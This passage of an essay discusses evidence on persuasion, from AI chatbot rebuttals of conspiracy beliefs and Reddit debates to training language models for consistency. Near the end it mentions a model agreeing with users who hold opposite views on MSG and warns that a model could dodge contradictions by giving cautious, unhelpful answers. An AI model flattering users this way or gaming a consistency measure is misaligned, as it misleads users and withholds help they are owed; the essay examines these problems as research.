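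The chatbot had a small model of each believer. It included what the person believed, how strongly, and on what evidence, all of which the person had given when asked. It had no information about the need that the belief was supposed to meet. A persuader can learn about as much in a few minutes by asking the tenant why he trusts his landlord.

It is unclear how much the tailoring contributed, because the 2024 experiments compared tailored rebuttals with an unrelated chat, not with a standard rebuttal. A good standard rebuttal might have worked nearly as well for people who relied on the most popular evidence, but it would have done little for someone with a personal reason, such as something his uncle saw in 1963.

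### From changing opinions to creating a concern

All these experiments changed opinions, but none was designed to make people care about consistency, and none measured whether they became more willing to repair conflicts among their beliefs. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because of good counter-evidence may still ignore contradictions among their other beliefs, like the tenant who changed his mind about his landlord after looking at the email.

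A side effect in the conspiracy experiments came closest to a more general change. After a conversation about one theory, people's average belief in a set of 15 widespread theories fell by about three points. They may have become slightly more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general. That would change how they judge one type of claim, but we can infer little from it about what they do when two of their own beliefs conflict.

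So the experiments refute the commenter's claim about influence in general, but only make it doubtful for consistency. Appeals that create a lasting concern may well be rarer than appeals that shift an opinion about housing policy. A persuader also gets much less feedback on whether they worked. She can find out in ten minutes whether the tenant has changed his mind about his landlord, but it may take her a year to find out whether he has started to care about contradictions. If each attempt takes a year to assess, even an appeal with a 15% chance of working is not much use to her.

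The hypocrisy experiments did get results with one procedure for everybody, but from people who already disliked being hypocrites.

### People in general, one person, and other kinds of mind

"A detailed model" could mean a model of people in general or a model of one person, and the evidence bears on the two differently.

A model of people in general can help a persuader without explaining why people change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made two freely available chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive on average.

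A model of one person is most useful where people differ in ways that matter. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, point out that two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they make different background assumptions. Suppose that two listeners both think a claim is 80% likely to be true if its source is reliable and 30% likely if it isn't. After hearing the evidence, one is 90% sure that the source is reliable and the other only 20% sure:

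- The first is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% confident of the claim.
- The second is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% confident of it.

A persuader who doesn't know that the second listener distrusts her source may keep citing it and get nowhere. If she does know, she can address that first. She needs only this fact about him, not a complete psychological profile.

Freeborn and colleagues suggest that conceding a point or showing empathy helps to bring such assumptions closer together. They studied 3,051 debates on a Reddit forum where people announce that a reply has changed their mind. Replies that made concessions or expressed empathy were more likely to succeed, while direct challenges were less likely to. But persuaders may concede more to people who already seem open to persuasion. Replies that used logic and evidence did slightly worse than others on the forum, whereas an emphasis on facts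 did best in the UK experiments, which are better evidence of what causes people to change their minds because they assigned strategies at random.

The persuader can't rely on what works on people when she faces an unfamiliar kind of mind. Shame, money, curiosity and habit may have no counterpart in it, so she doesn't know which 20 appeals to list, let alone how many would work. The commenter's claim is most plausible for this kind of mind. If the mind also lacked working rules of inference, she could leave arguments off the list.

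Even so, she could experiment. Scientists trained honeybees to visit a coloured card by putting sugar water on it long before anyone knew much about a bee's brain. They needed to know one thing that bees want and to repeat the trial many times. But they changed only where the bees flew. To make a strange mind repair its own conflicts, she would have to recognize when it had one, which may be difficult if she can't yet tell what it believes.

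### Training without arguing

Language models are a partly unfamiliar kind of mind, if they are minds at all, and their developers can change them without persuading them. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training these models to be consistent. In one example, a model agrees with a user who says that the food additive MSG is harmful, and also agrees with a user who says it is safe. Each answer may look fine alone, so the paper proposes scoring related answers together, for instance with 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they conflict, and adjusting the model to raise its average score. Earlier researchers have used similar methods to make a newly learned fact affect a model's answers to related questions. This training works more like the pill that would have made the tenant mind contradictions than like persuasion, because it gives the model no argument for being consistent.

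The trainer must be able to recognise a conflict and collect questions that might reveal one, but she doesn't need to understand how the model produces its answers. She needs less understanding than the commenter supposed, though she can also adjust the model's mind directly and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with the tenant. A poor measure can still mislead her. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, so they suggest rewarding helpfulness as well. Two answers can also agree and both be wrong. And a model that has stopped contradicting itself on the kinds of question in its training may still leave other conflicts unresolved when someone points them out.
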